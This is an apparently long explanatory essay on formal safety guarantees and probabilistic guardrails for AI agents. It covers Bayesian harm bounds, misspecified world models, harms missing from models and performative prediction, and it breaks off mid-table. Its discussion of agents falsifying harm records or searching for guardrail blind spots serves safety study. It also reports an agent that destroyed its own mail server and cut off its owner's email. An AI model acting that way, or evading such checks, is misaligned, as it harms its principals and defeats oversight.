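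Proponents of guaranteed safe AI want world models that can express both kinds of uncertainty, and the formal definition by Dalrymple and colleagues allows this. In the original 2024 ARIA programme thesis, Dalrymple asked for a guarantee that limits the probability of unsafe behavior for every member of an infinite family of plausible starting conditions. In the 2026 version, Ammann kept the aim of combining the two kinds of uncertainty and listed imprecise probabilistic models as a step beyond ordinary probabilistic ones.

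Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning and decision-making in which each hypothesis is a set of distributions, so a hypothesis can be exact about some things and leave others unspecified. One hypothesis about the room might be that the noise is normal while the window is closed and can be anything while it is open. The agent chooses the policy with the best expected result in the worst case.

The worst case in a credal set may change after an observation, so an agent might abandon a plan that it had correctly judged best. Infra-Bayesianism uses a more general object, the *infradistribution*, which also tracks the results the agent would have had if events had gone differently. This allows the agent to stick to its original plan.

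*Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, an explanation of Dalrymple's approach, gives a practical reason to use the theory. Many sciences have several competing theories, so a model of the world will look more like a collection of models, and it is hard to be sure that the collection includes the correct one. A modeler can use a set of distributions to include all the serious candidates without deciding how likely each one is.

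In an online discussion of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, one commenter considered it "very likely to be totally unworkable" to build an interpretable infra-Bayesian model that predicts the world as well as the AI system does, even with vast amounts of AI labor. A defender can again answer that a sound over-approximation doesn't need to predict the world that well.

But a model that includes too many distributions will rule out useful actions, as in the chatbot example. Suppose the set allows up to a 1 in 10,000 chance that any given email leads to serious harm. Over a year of 73,000 emails, the upper probability of harm is then more than 99.9%, and the verifier will reject the agent even if its emails are harmless. To meet the yearly target, the modeler has to exclude every distribution in which the chance per email is above 1.4 × 10⁻⁸. The verifier can then accept the agent, but the guarantee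 fails if the modeler excluded the true distribution.

A set between these extremes exists for the room, because the physics is simple and three weeks of readings can support a useful limit on large disturbances. Such a set may also exist for some of an agent's actions. A set that allows any behavior by the recipient is still small enough if the action gives the recipient no new means of causing harm, as with an email that only confirms the time of a meeting. No such set exists for an email that contains advice, code or a laboratory method, unless someone can justify a limit on what readers will do with it.

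## Guarantees that average over many world models

An ambiguity set gives all its distributions equal standing, so one far-fetched member can make the bound useless. A Bayesian guarantee instead gives each candidate world model, or *theory*, a probability. The probability of a theory τ before any data is its *prior*, P(τ), and its probability given the data D is its *posterior*, P(τ | D). By Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to the prior times the probability of the data under the theory:

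P(τ | D) ∝ P(τ) × P(D | τ).

Suppose an engineer has two theories about the one-room example. The calm theory includes only the normal noise. The gust theory adds the 1 in 10,000 gusts described earlier, and its prior is 1%. After 1,000 readings without a gust, its posterior is still 0.91%, because such a run has a 90% chance even if the gust theory is true. The first gust would make the gust theory almost certain, since a reading of 2 degrees is more than 10⁸⁰ times as probable under that theory as under the calm one.

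Until then, the posterior-weighted average of the two theories' predictions gives a failure chance of about 9 × 10⁻⁷ per step. If the gust theory is true, the real chance is 10⁻⁴, about a hundred times higher.

### Heeding the most alarming plausible theory

In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* (2024), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed a more cautious rule. Under this rule, an AI system should reject an action if any plausible theory predicts that it would cause major harm. If the correct theory is among the plausible ones and none of them predicts major harm, the action is safe. Ordinary training tends to pick one explanation that fits the data, and its predictions can be confidently wrong in cases where equally good explanations predict something else. Bengio suggested a prior that favors simple theories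 by giving a theory that takes L bits to write down a weight of 2⁻ᴸ.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into theorems. It assumes a possibly infinite list of theories that includes the true theory τ* with a prior above zero. Each theory gives a probability of harm, P(H = 1 | x, τ, D), where x describes the situation and the proposed action.

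The simpler theorem covers independent observations that all come from the same distribution. If the theories are all distinct, the posterior of τ* then converges to 1. Let τ̃ be the theory with the largest product of posterior and predicted probability of harm. After some finite number of observations, it is always true that

P(H = 1 | x, τ*, D) ≤ P(H = 1 | x, τ̃, D).

The bound holds once τ* has the highest posterior, because τ̃ can then have the largest product only if it predicts at least as much harm as τ*. In the room, τ̃ is the gust theory even at a posterior of 0.91%, because the calm theory predicts almost no risk. The theorem doesn't specify how many observations this takes, so an engineer can't use it to tell whether the bound already holds.

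### When observations depend on one another

Because an agent's observations usually depend on its earlier actions, the posterior of the true theory may never approach 1, but it is unlikely to fall very far. Bengio and colleagues show that its inverse, 1/P(τ* | D), is a supermartingale, like the certificates for controllers. By the gambler's argument, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior never falls below δ times its prior, P(τ*). For a prior of 1% and δ = 5%, this limit is 0.05%.

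The guardrail can therefore ignore theories with very low posteriors. It ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one that holds at least a share α of the combined posterior of itself and all the theories above it. If α < δ × P(τ*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, at all times and for every proposed action,

P(H = 1 | x, τ*, D) ≤ the highest probability of harm under any theory kept.

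In this example, α must be below 0.0005. If the leading theory has a posterior of 50%, the guardrail keeps at most about 1,400 theories. But under Bengio's proposal, a theory that takes 100 bits to write down has a prior of around 10⁻³⁰, and the limit rises above 10³¹ theories. A full theory of the world would take far more than 100 bits.

The theorem is also relevant to agents that might falsify the record of harm. A theory about harm and a theory about *recorded* harm predict the same data as long as the records are correct. After a falsification, the data fit the theory about recorded harm better. If α is small enough, the guardrail very probably keeps both theories until the first falsification, so it can reject that act if the correct theory counts it as harmful.

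### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain rewards. Each of the ten options had a random subset of ten possible features. A hidden list determined which features were valuable, and an option's average reward was the number of valuable features it had. The agent knew each option's features and initially assigned equal probability to all 1,024 possible lists. If a reward exceeded a threshold, the bandit exploded and the episode ended, so the most rewarding options were also the most dangerous. Episodes lasted at most 25 steps.

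Each guardrail blocked any option whose estimated chance of an explosion exceeded a limit C. The researchers compared guardrails that estimated this chance using the posterior average, the single cautious theory τ̃, the worst of the theories kept at various values of α, and the true list. They ran 10,000 episodes for each setting.

With a small C, the guardrail that used the average prevented all explosions, and the one given the true list prevented nearly all. With C = 0.1, explosions were common even with the guardrail given the true list, since 25 actions with a 10% risk each would cause an explosion in 93% of episodes. The guardrail that used the worst theory blocked almost everything when α was near 0 and almost nothing when α was near 1. At intermediate values of α, it performed about as well as the guardrail that used the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

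The theorem is of little help in choosing a useful α here. The true list has a prior of 1/1,024, so 95% confidence requires α below 0.00005, and the guardrail blocks almost everything when α is that small. The experiment also could not test the assumption that the true theory has a positive prior, because the true list was always among the 1,024 candidates.

### When every candidate is wrong

Suppose the engineer considers only normal noise with mean zero and any variance, but the true process has gusts. As readings accumulate, the posterior converges to a variance of 0.0104, the variance of the true noise. Under that model, the chance of an unsafe deviation at a given step is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷. The true failure rate is about 10⁻⁴, five trillion times higher.

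More data makes this estimate worse. With few readings, the posterior still gives some weight to large variances, which make large deviations more likely. The table shows the averaged estimate for a standard vague prior on the variance, assuming the first 100 readings contain no gust.

| Readings | Estimated chance of an unsafe deviation per step |
|---|---|
| 10 | 6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 100 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Unlimited | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
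| True failure rate | 10⁻⁴ |

The gusts eventually appear in the data, each nearly 20 standard deviations from the mean. But Bayes' rule only compares the candidates with one another. Every normal distribution that fits the ordinary readings makes a gust almost impossible, so there is no better candidate to shift probability to.

Berk (1966) showed in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* that the posterior under a wrong model ends up confined to the candidates closest to the truth. The distance from the true distribution p to a model q is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average of log(p(z)/q(z)) over observations z drawn from p. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) extended the result to much larger classes of models, and Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013) gave examples of the extra assumptions it needs in *On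 Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*.

If several theories are equally close to the truth, the posterior may never settle on one. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin where the only theories with positive prior probability are two opposite biases, such as 60% heads and 40% heads. After 10,000 tosses, a typical surplus of 100 heads or tails gives odds of about 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1 in favor of one of these false theories. As the tosses continue, the posterior will keep switching between near certainty in one theory and near certainty in the other.

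The closest theory can also be badly wrong about harm, because the divergence averages over all observations and most of them are harmless. The true noise in the room has a divergence of only 0.0185 from the closest normal distribution, about the same as between two normal distributions whose standard deviations differ by 15%. When the true theory is missing, the theorem for independent data bounds the risk under the closest theories, and in this example that risk is practically zero.

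### Repairs and their costs

The most direct fix is to consider more theories. Even with a prior of 10⁻³⁰, a gust theory would become more probable than the normal distributions at the first gust. But each added theory takes prior probability from the others, which requires a lower α and lengthens the search for the worst theory. Until a gust occurs, the averaged risk also depends almost entirely on the prior. After 1,000 calm readings, a prior of 1% for the gust theory gives a risk of about 9 × 10⁻⁷ per step, while a prior of 0.01% gives about 9 × 10⁻⁹.

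Another repair is to *temper* the posterior by raising the probability of the data to a power η between 0 and 1:

P(τ | D) ∝ P(τ) × P(D | τ)^η.

With η = 0.01, each observation counts as a hundredth of an observation. The typical odds after 10,000 coin tosses fall from 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1 to about 1.5 to 1, and the average of the two theories gives heads a probability of 52% or 48%, close to the truth. For the room, tempering only delays the error. The closest normal distribution is the same for every η, and the posterior needs a hundred times as many readings to become as concentrated on it. Tempering also slows learning when the class includes the truth, so a single gust would multiply the odds of the gust theory by about six instead of 10⁸⁰.

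The guardrail can also use the worst plausible theory instead of the average. This does not help if all the theories are normal distributions. Even a variance 10% higher than 0.0104, which 10,000 readings would practically rule out, gives a risk of only 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ per step. But if the gust theory is included with a prior of 1%, the worst-case rule gives a risk of at least 10⁻⁴, the correct value, before any gust has occurred, while the average is still a hundred times too low.

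The drawback is excessive caution. After 1,000 calm readings, a theory with ten times as many gusts keeps about 37% of its original weight relative to the calm theory. If it is also on the list, the bound is ten times the true risk. When observations may depend on one another, a theory can also predict that everything stays normal until the next action, which then causes a disaster. Such a theory fits past data as well as the true theory does. If it is also as simple, any guardrail that keeps the true theory must keep this one too, and will reject the action. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution among their open problems and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behavior might reduce it.

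### LawZero's safety case

Bengio has since launched LawZero, a nonprofit that is developing what it calls a Scientist AI. In *Introducing LawZero*, he described the aim as a system without goals or memory that gives posterior probabilities for statements and can judge the actions that other AI agents propose.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents a formal safety argument for this system. The system's central component, the Predictor, is a neural network trained to approximate the posterior. The training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", and training never rewards the network for the real-world effects of its answers. A guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted probability of harm too much. Because that probability is averaged over theories, the guardrail protects less than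 the worst-case rule when a theory that predicts harm has a low posterior.

The argument again assumes that at least one correct theory is available. To support this assumption, the paper allows theories of any length written in natural language, mathematics or computer code, which can express every known scientific model. This class certainly includes theories that describe the gusts. But the length of a correct theory still determines its prior, and a system with limited computing power may never evaluate it. The paper also measures safety relative to the posterior, not the truth. A network that exactly matched the posterior over normal distributions in the room would count as honest, even though it underestimated the risk by a factor of five trillion. The paper leaves open whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards.

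The main theorem instead bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous network. A network is dangerous if, under the exact posterior, it causes too much harm even behind the guardrail. Among randomly initialized networks with about the same training loss, let R be the largest share that is dangerous, and let C be the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The chance of a dangerous network is then at most C × R.

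Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. For example, a mental-health chatbot might harm 100 users only if the guardrail misjudged 100 critical messages to each of them. If 1% of networks made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They call this figure illustrative, and the theorem does not assume independence. But a network's errors often have a common cause. If one network in a million had a blind spot that made it approve all these messages, R would be at least 10⁻⁶. Nobody can compute R or C directly, so the theorem does not yet give a number. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

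### From the exact posterior to a neural network

The 2024 theorems use exact posteriors, which nobody can compute for a rich class of theories, so the practical plan is to train a neural network to estimate them. Bengio notes in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that such estimates can converge to the exact posterior with more computing power, without more data.

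The network will make errors at any finite size. Bengio considers spurious theories relatively harmless because they mostly make the system too cautious. More training can correct slightly inaccurate probabilities, or a margin can allow for them. The most dangerous error is to miss a plausible theory. Drawing samples from the network will not reveal the omission, because the network almost never produces a theory to which it assigns a low probability. Bengio's remedies are to search more widely during training and to make sure that the network covers every theory in the scientific literature, though it could still miss a theory that nobody has formulated.

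The 2026 safety case assumes that the network converges to the posterior on nearly all the questions it receives in use. After any finite amount of training, the network may still be overconfident on rare questions. An agent that searches for actions the guardrail will approve might find these cases, and the 2024 paper lists this possibility as an open problem.

Very small probabilities are also hard to learn. Suppose the posterior probability of harm from an email is one in a million, but the network estimates one in 100 million. Under the usual logarithmic loss, this hundredfold error adds less than 0.000004 to the average loss on such emails, so training does little to correct it. But the error makes the email appear to meet the limit of 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ derived earlier when it does not.

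One can test whether a network's probabilities at least agree with one another. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked seven leading language models for the probability of an event, the probabilities of its possible hidden causes, and the probability of the event given each cause. The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the totals implied by their other answers by 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average. Three other models had substantial inconsistencies that persisted when Potash reworded the questions. In every model, larger inconsistencies were associated with larger errors, so the test can flag unreliable answers even when nobody knows the correct ones.

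None of these models had LawZero's training, which penalizes such inconsistencies. The true probabilities in the test lay between 10% and 90%, so the results are weak evidence about risks of one in a million. Consistency also does not guarantee accuracy, since the exact posterior over normal distributions would pass the test perfectly and still fail to account for the gusts.

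## Events the world model cannot describe

In the one-room example, the normal distribution gives a 2-degree disturbance from a gust far too low a probability, but an engineer who hears about the open window can correct the noise model. Other harms are missing from the model altogether. If the room has a gas heater with a blocked flue, carbon monoxide can kill the occupants while the temperature stays on target. The model's only variable is the temperature deviation, so it cannot assign any probability to carbon monoxide poisoning.

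### Events need variables

In probability theory, an event is a set of possible outcomes, and a model gives probabilities only to sets that can be defined with its variables. Suppose engineers have verified a delivery robot's controller using a model of the robot's position and speed. An outcome is then a record of position and speed at every step. "The robot enters the road" is an event because it is the set of records that include a position in the road. "The battery catches fire" is not an event in this model, because the battery may burn in only one of two runs with identical records, and no set of records can include one run without the other.

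If a fire is possible whatever the robot's positions and speeds, the events in the model give no useful bound on its probability. The only event that covers every fire is the set of all runs, which has probability 1, and the only event that contains nothing but fires is the empty set, which has probability 0. Widening the noise or using an ambiguity set, even one that contains every distribution over positions and speeds, changes the probabilities of existing events but adds no new ones. The model needs another variable, such as the battery's temperature, which someone has to think to include.

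Proofs about software have a related gap, because they usually assume that a memory cell keeps its value until the program changes it. In many memory chips, however, reading one row of cells rapidly and repeatedly can flip bits in neighboring rows, an effect called Rowhammer. The software model can represent the flipped bit but rules it out, since no instruction wrote to that cell. To predict the flip, the model would need variables for the electric charge in the cells and for how often the program has read nearby rows. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware.

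### Could anyone know that nothing is missing?

The third criterion in the definition of guaranteed safe AI is that the world model should include "all potential future effects" relevant to the safety specification. The robot's model meets this criterion if the specification covers only position and speed, but not if the specification requires that no person come to harm.

Someone must translate "harm" into the model's variables before verification, and the translation loses whatever those variables cannot express. The verifier cannot detect this loss. Considering every world model that the formal definition allows would not help, because they all share a set of states fixed in advance.

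People therefore have to check the criterion by comparing the model with the world. They may notice a missing variable, such as the battery, but a search that finds nothing missing can only be evidence that the model is complete, not proof. An important variable is unlikely to be missing for a laboratory pendulum, a simple device that physicists have studied for centuries, but a household robot has no comparable history. In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young (2025) argues from information theory that any specification of an ambiguous concept such as harm must be incomplete. If that is correct, some harms will always be missing, and the practical question is how likely they are.

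### Missing causes in reactors and rockets

Nuclear engineers call this problem *completeness uncertainty*. Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017) distinguish known gaps from unknown ones in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A risk assessment might knowingly leave out earthquakes, accidents during shutdown, or the effects of aging. For a known gap, analysts can make pessimistic assumptions and show that the missing item would still add little risk. They cannot do this for a gap nobody has noticed, so the guidance leaves unknown gaps to other methods, such as safety margins.

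A safety margin can protect against causes that nobody predicted. A vessel built for twice the expected pressure will survive many unforeseen events that raise the pressure. But the designer must know that pressure is the quantity that matters, and for an open-ended agent it is unclear which quantity needs one.

Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, instead add an event called "unknown causes" to the model. Let P_K be the calculated probability of failure from known causes and P_T the total probability of failure, judged from the record of similar systems. If known and unknown causes are independent, the probability of failure from unknown causes is

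P_U = (P_T − P_K)/(1 − P_K).

They note that even the best launch vehicles have failed about once in 200 launches. If engineers calculate a risk of 1 in 1,000 for a new rocket, but it is only as reliable as the best earlier ones, then P_U, the risk from unknown causes, is about 0.4%, four times the calculated risk. The method can estimate this risk without identifying the causes, but it requires a record of similar systems, which general AI agents lack.

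In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett estimate that the Space Shuttle's risk just before the Challenger disaster was about five times what a detailed assessment would have predicted. However, they class the causes of both Shuttle accidents as underappreciated, not unknown. Engineers already knew that the rubber seals could fail in the cold and that falling foam could damage the orbiter. The factor of five therefore mostly reflects underestimated probabilities, and it doesn't show how much risk came from events nobody could have described.

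### When a new possibility comes to light

When someone discovers an event missing from the model, the model's probabilities have to change, but Bayes' rule only redistributes probability among possibilities already in the model. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) develops a theory of choice for people whose awareness grows. A state there specifies which consequence each available act would have, so two acts with two possible consequences give 2² = 4 states. Discovering a third consequence raises the number to 3² = 9. Discovering a third act instead splits each old state in two, giving 2³ = 8.

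Their main result is that, under certain axioms about preferences, the old states keep their relative probabilities when new ones are added. Suppose the robot has a 99% chance of arriving safely and a 1% chance of a collision, and its designers then learn about battery fires. If they give a fire a probability of 2%, the other two probabilities fall to 97.02% and 0.98%, still in the ratio 99 to 1. But the theory does not determine the 2%. Karni and Vierø (2014) later extended it to people who expect to discover unknown consequences, so that it can represent how likely they think a discovery is. Those beliefs are inferred from people's choices, so they need not match the true risk.

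The old ratios may also need to change, because *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) points out that becoming aware of a possibility can be informative. If the battery is dangerous because the manufacturer used cheap parts, the brakes may be unreliable too, and the estimated collision risk should rise.

The specification may need revision along with the probabilities. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent whose goal refers to things that its new model of the world no longer contains. For example, programmers might define an agent's goal about temperature in terms of the movement of atoms, and the agent might then adopt a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects.

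De Blanc proposes translating each new state into a mixture of old ones and deriving its value from theirs. The translation should make the old and new models' predictions about movements and observations match as closely as possible. In a small test, an agent wanted to stand at the right end of a corridor that it believed had four positions but actually had five. The best translation matched the new ends with the old ends and divided the new middle position about equally between the two old inner positions, so the goal still referred to the right end.

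This method, which de Blanc calls ad hoc, cannot create new concerns, though it preserves old ones. If the robot's old states contain only positions and speeds, the translation must turn "at the door and on fire" into some mixture of those states, most naturally "at the door". The translated specification would then count the delivery as successful even though the robot is on fire.

### Estimating the chance of something unseen

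Statisticians can sometimes estimate the probability that the next observation will belong to a type not yet seen, called the *missing mass*, without describing the unseen types. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) explains that the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) traces the method to I. J. Good and Alan Turing's work on breaking the Enigma cipher in the Second World War.

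Suppose a company has 10,000 incident records, and 37 types of incident appear only once. The estimated chance that the next record is of a new type is 37/10,000, or 0.37%. This is because, if we remove one record at random, there is exactly a 0.37% chance that its type does not appear among the other 9,999, and the next record should be new about as often. If the estimate is right, the chance of at least one new type in the next 100 records is about 31%.

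This reasoning requires the future to resemble the past. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) states the standard assumption that observations are independent and come from one fixed distribution. Even then, the error can be large. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that, for the least favorable distribution, the average squared error is about 0.61 divided by the number of observations. With 10,000 records, the typical error is then about 0.8 percentage points, twice the estimate itself. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee that the ratio of the estimate to the true value approaches 1 as data accumulate.

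To get an estimate as low as the limit of 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ per email derived earlier, a company would need at least 70 million records with no more than one type seen only once. The estimate also doesn't measure how serious the next new type will be.

Good–Turing estimation also depends on what the records contain. If a robot's log lists only position and speed, a run with a battery fire may look like any other run, and nobody will count it as a new type. The method therefore does not cover harms that leave no trace in the records. It still improves on methods that cover only the types people can list beforehand, because it also covers types they would recognize when they saw them.

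### Agents that search for new means

The robot's battery catches fire at a rate that depends on the battery and how people use the robot. Engineers can measure that rate, and the controller does not search for ways to raise it. An agent that searches through many plans, however, can make a rare event common.

Suppose one plan in a million works through some mechanism that the world model omits, and that such plans achieve the agent's goal better than any others. A system that picks plans at random will use the mechanism about once in a million tries. An agent that takes the best of ten million independently generated plans will almost certainly use it, because the chance that none of them does is about 1 in 22,000. The verifier can make this more likely by removing plans whose harm it can predict, which leaves less competition for plans whose harm it cannot express. Dalrymple and colleagues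 similarly warn that specifications may need to be highly accurate when the system they constrain is good at optimizing.

An agent may also take actions that its designers never considered. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent that had to keep a secret for someone other than its owner. It could have asked that person to change their password, but it destroyed its own mail server instead, which also left its owner without email. The paper compares this to the frame problem, the difficulty of telling an AI program everything that an action changes and leaves unchanged. A world model containing only messages and recipients would have shown the secret staying safe, but not the owner losing email. A more capable agent might have foreseen the damage to its owner, but it would also have known more ways to keep a secret, some of which its designers might not have considered.

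This search undermines Good–Turing estimation, because a new agent's plans are not drawn from the same distribution as the old records. Designers can also use capable AI systems to look for missing variables, which should close many gaps. But missing even one mechanism that an agent might use would leave the system unsafe.

### Protection against harms that nobody has named

One response is to add an unnamed variable that may change the other variables arbitrarily, much as Dalrymple and colleagues leave human behavior open. The earlier room model does this by allowing rare disturbances of any size. It covers a broken thermostat as well as an open window, as long as all such disturbances together are rare enough.

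This works well for unknown causes of a known harm, but it does not cover carbon monoxide, which can kill without affecting the temperature. The modeler could let the unnamed influence cause harm directly. But then, as with the chatbot, the verifier would reject everything unless the model included a limit on how often this happens, which is the number nobody knew how to estimate.

An *allow-list* permits only actions that people have already judged safe, which removes the need to predict harm. For example, a customer-service agent might choose among 50 approved replies. The list excludes harmful actions that nobody has thought of, but it also excludes most useful actions. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro recommend something similar and ask whether hardware could enforce the principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the access its task requires.

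Allow-lists work best when the actions are few and have a long record of safe use. But a list describes actions in a particular vocabulary, which can leave out what makes an action dangerous. Almost every program needs permission to read memory, and a Rowhammer attack needs little else. Limiting how fast a program can read the same row of memory would help, but only someone who knew about the effect would think to add that limit.

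Physical isolation removes a means of causing harm, whatever the agent intends. A computer with no outside connection cannot send an email, and a battery in a fireproof container can burn without hurting anyone. Young proposes physically enforced limits like these, which do not depend on the state of the software. Isolation can stop even harms that nobody has imagined, if they need the blocked channel and nobody has overlooked another channel. But an isolated agent is useful only if people receive output from it, such as advice or code, and that output can cause harm. Guaranteed safe AI proposals therefore use a verifier to check the output before release, which again requires a model of what people will do with it.

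### The appeal to known physics

The most ambitious response is to build the model from physics. A battery fire, carbon monoxide and a flipped bit are all arrangements of particles and fields, so a sufficiently detailed physical model can describe all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the best current theories are completely accurate in some domains, and that effects such as quantum gravity appear irrelevant to present AI systems. The specification could then require the system to stay within those domains.

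Tegmark and Omohundro rely on the fact that no AI system, however intelligent, can do what is physically impossible. They want hardware that runs only programs carrying a proof of compliance, and sensors that detect tampering. They also argue that if a safety property of a finite system has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI may find. This is a good reason to want a proof, but even a proven property may still be violated through something that the description of the system omits.

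Simple physical limits can be very strong. A robot that cannot exceed 2 meters per second cannot drive into a person 100 meters away within ten seconds, whatever its plan. But even a simple limit must account for everything present. The electrical energy stored in a lithium-ion battery does not bound the damage the battery can do, because its materials also burn, and the fire can release several times that energy.

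Nobody can compute with a full physical model of a larger system, so engineers would need sound over-approximations of that model. The unsolved problems that Tegmark and Omohundro list include bounding the errors of such approximations and proving that sensors will detect every physically possible attack.

Writing the specification would be a further obstacle. A model of every particle in a house includes every way a person could come to harm, but the verifier can use those events only if someone specifies which arrangements of particles count as harm. Such a physical description is feasible for "the device stays inside the building", but for "nobody in the building comes to harm" it would have to cover injury, poisoning and every other kind of harm, and that list could be incomplete in the same way as the robot's model.

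## When the agent changes the world it was verified in

Closed-loop verification covers an agent that changes its surroundings, provided that those changes are changes to the system's state, as when a heater raises a room's temperature. Problems arise when deploying the agent changes the transition law itself.

Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in. Its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But people may drive more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them, and the figure may then no longer hold. A proof has the same weakness if its model of human drivers comes from recordings made before the cars arrived.

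### Predictions that affect their own outcomes

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is about. For example, a bank that considers a borrower risky charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. D(θ) is the data distribution that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. Ordinary machine learning assumes that this distribution is the same for every θ.

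A model is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower expected loss on the data that the first model's deployment produces, so retraining on those data would leave it unchanged. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower expected loss when each is measured on the data its own deployment produces. One of the paper's examples, with numbers filled in here, shows the difference. A coin's chance of heads is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 75% is stable, because the chance of heads is then exactly 75%. But the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is about 83%, which raises the chance of heads to about 77%. That forecast is nearly seven points too high, but it also makes the outcome easier to predict, which lowers the expected squared error by more than the inaccuracy raises it.

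Developers usually respond to shifting data by retraining. Whether repeated retraining converges depends on three constants. The sensitivity ε limits how far the data distribution moves, in Wasserstein-1 distance, per unit change in the parameters θ. The constant β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes with the parameters or the data, and γ is a lower limit on how strongly the loss curves upward. Perdomo and colleagues proved that a round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If ε < γ/β, repeated retraining converges to a single stable model. At or above that value, it can fail to converge, and there may be no stable model at all. For example, if the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise, the forecast alternates between 0 and 1 forever under retraining.

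### A certificate for the wrong law

Suppose the room in the worked example also loses 0.2 degrees per step through a window, and the engineer has the heater add a constant θ to offset the loss. The occupants open the window wider when the heater gives off more heat, so the loss becomes 0.2 + 0.5θ.

The engineer measures the loss before adding any offset, sets θ = 0.2 and verifies the controller. In the model, the loss and the offset cancel, so the certified bound on the probability of failure within 100 steps is again 5.5 × 10⁻¹². After deployment, the loss rises to 0.3. The room's average deviation settles at −0.2 degrees, and the real failure probability is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, nearly 40 times the certified bound.

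Measuring the loss again and updating the offset gives θ = 0.3, then 0.35, approaching 0.4, where the loss is also 0.4. The certificate holds at that point because its model matches the room with this controller in it. The updates converge because the sensitivity here is 0.5, below γ/β, which is 1 for squared error. With a sensitivity of 1.5, each correction would be larger than the last, and after the third deployment the average deviation would tend toward −1.35 degrees, well into the unsafe range.

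Let P_π be the transition law that holds while policy π is in use. A verifier with data from an old policy π₀ proves a bound for π under P_π₀, but deploying π changes the law to P_π, so the bound has to hold under P_π. A fixed point of retraining is a natural place to look for such a bound, since the data collected there come from the law that the policy itself brings about. A policy at a fixed point is stable, meaning that retraining would not change it, but it could still fail half the time.

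### Results for control and reinforcement learning

Cai, Han and Cao extended the theory to controllers in *Performative Control for Linear Dynamical Systems* (2024). In their systems, the matrix that maps the current state to the next one varies randomly, with a distribution that depends on the policy. Assuming bounded noise and a strongly convex cost, they proved that retraining converges to a unique stable controller if a weighted sum of the sensitivities at all time steps is small enough.

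For strongly stable systems, a small total sensitivity is enough. In unstable systems, early disturbances grow, so meeting the condition requires early sensitivities that are exponentially small in the length of the horizon. Cai and colleagues simulated an investor trading ten stocks over 60 days, with the same sensitivities arranged in different orders. With unstable dynamics, retraining diverged when the sensitivities decreased over time or came in random order, but not when they increased.

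*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) implies that, for prediction, a developer can reach stability without any limit on sensitivity by choosing at random among several models. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) shows that this only partly carries over to agents that act over many steps. With finitely many states and actions, a random mixture of policies can always reach *local* stability, which means roughly that no small change in policy yields a first-order improvement. But some locally stable mixtures still do much worse than another policy would in the same environments. Ruling this out requires a limit on how far deployment can shift the transition probabilities. Even then, if the learner sees only sampled runs, a gap can remain however long it trains, and this gap grows with the size of the shift and the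 effective horizon.

These theorems concern cost and reward, and none of them bounds a probability of failure. They help find a policy whose data come from the right distribution, but that policy still has to be verified.

### The plan that looks safest

Errors in a world model can also undermine a guarantee when nobody reacts to the agent, because a search for safe plans favors plans whose risk the model underestimates. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot whose model has lost track of a hidden obstacle. The model predicts a clear path, so the planner may choose it.

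Suppose an agent generates 1,000 plans, each with a true risk of 10⁻⁴. The model's estimates of log₁₀ risk have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so about two-thirds of the estimates are within a factor of ten of the true risk. The lowest of 1,000 such estimates is on average 3.24 standard deviations below the mean. The plan that looks safest therefore has an estimated risk of about 10⁻⁷·², more than a thousand times lower than its true risk.

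| Plans compared | Apparent risk of the safest-looking plan | True risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
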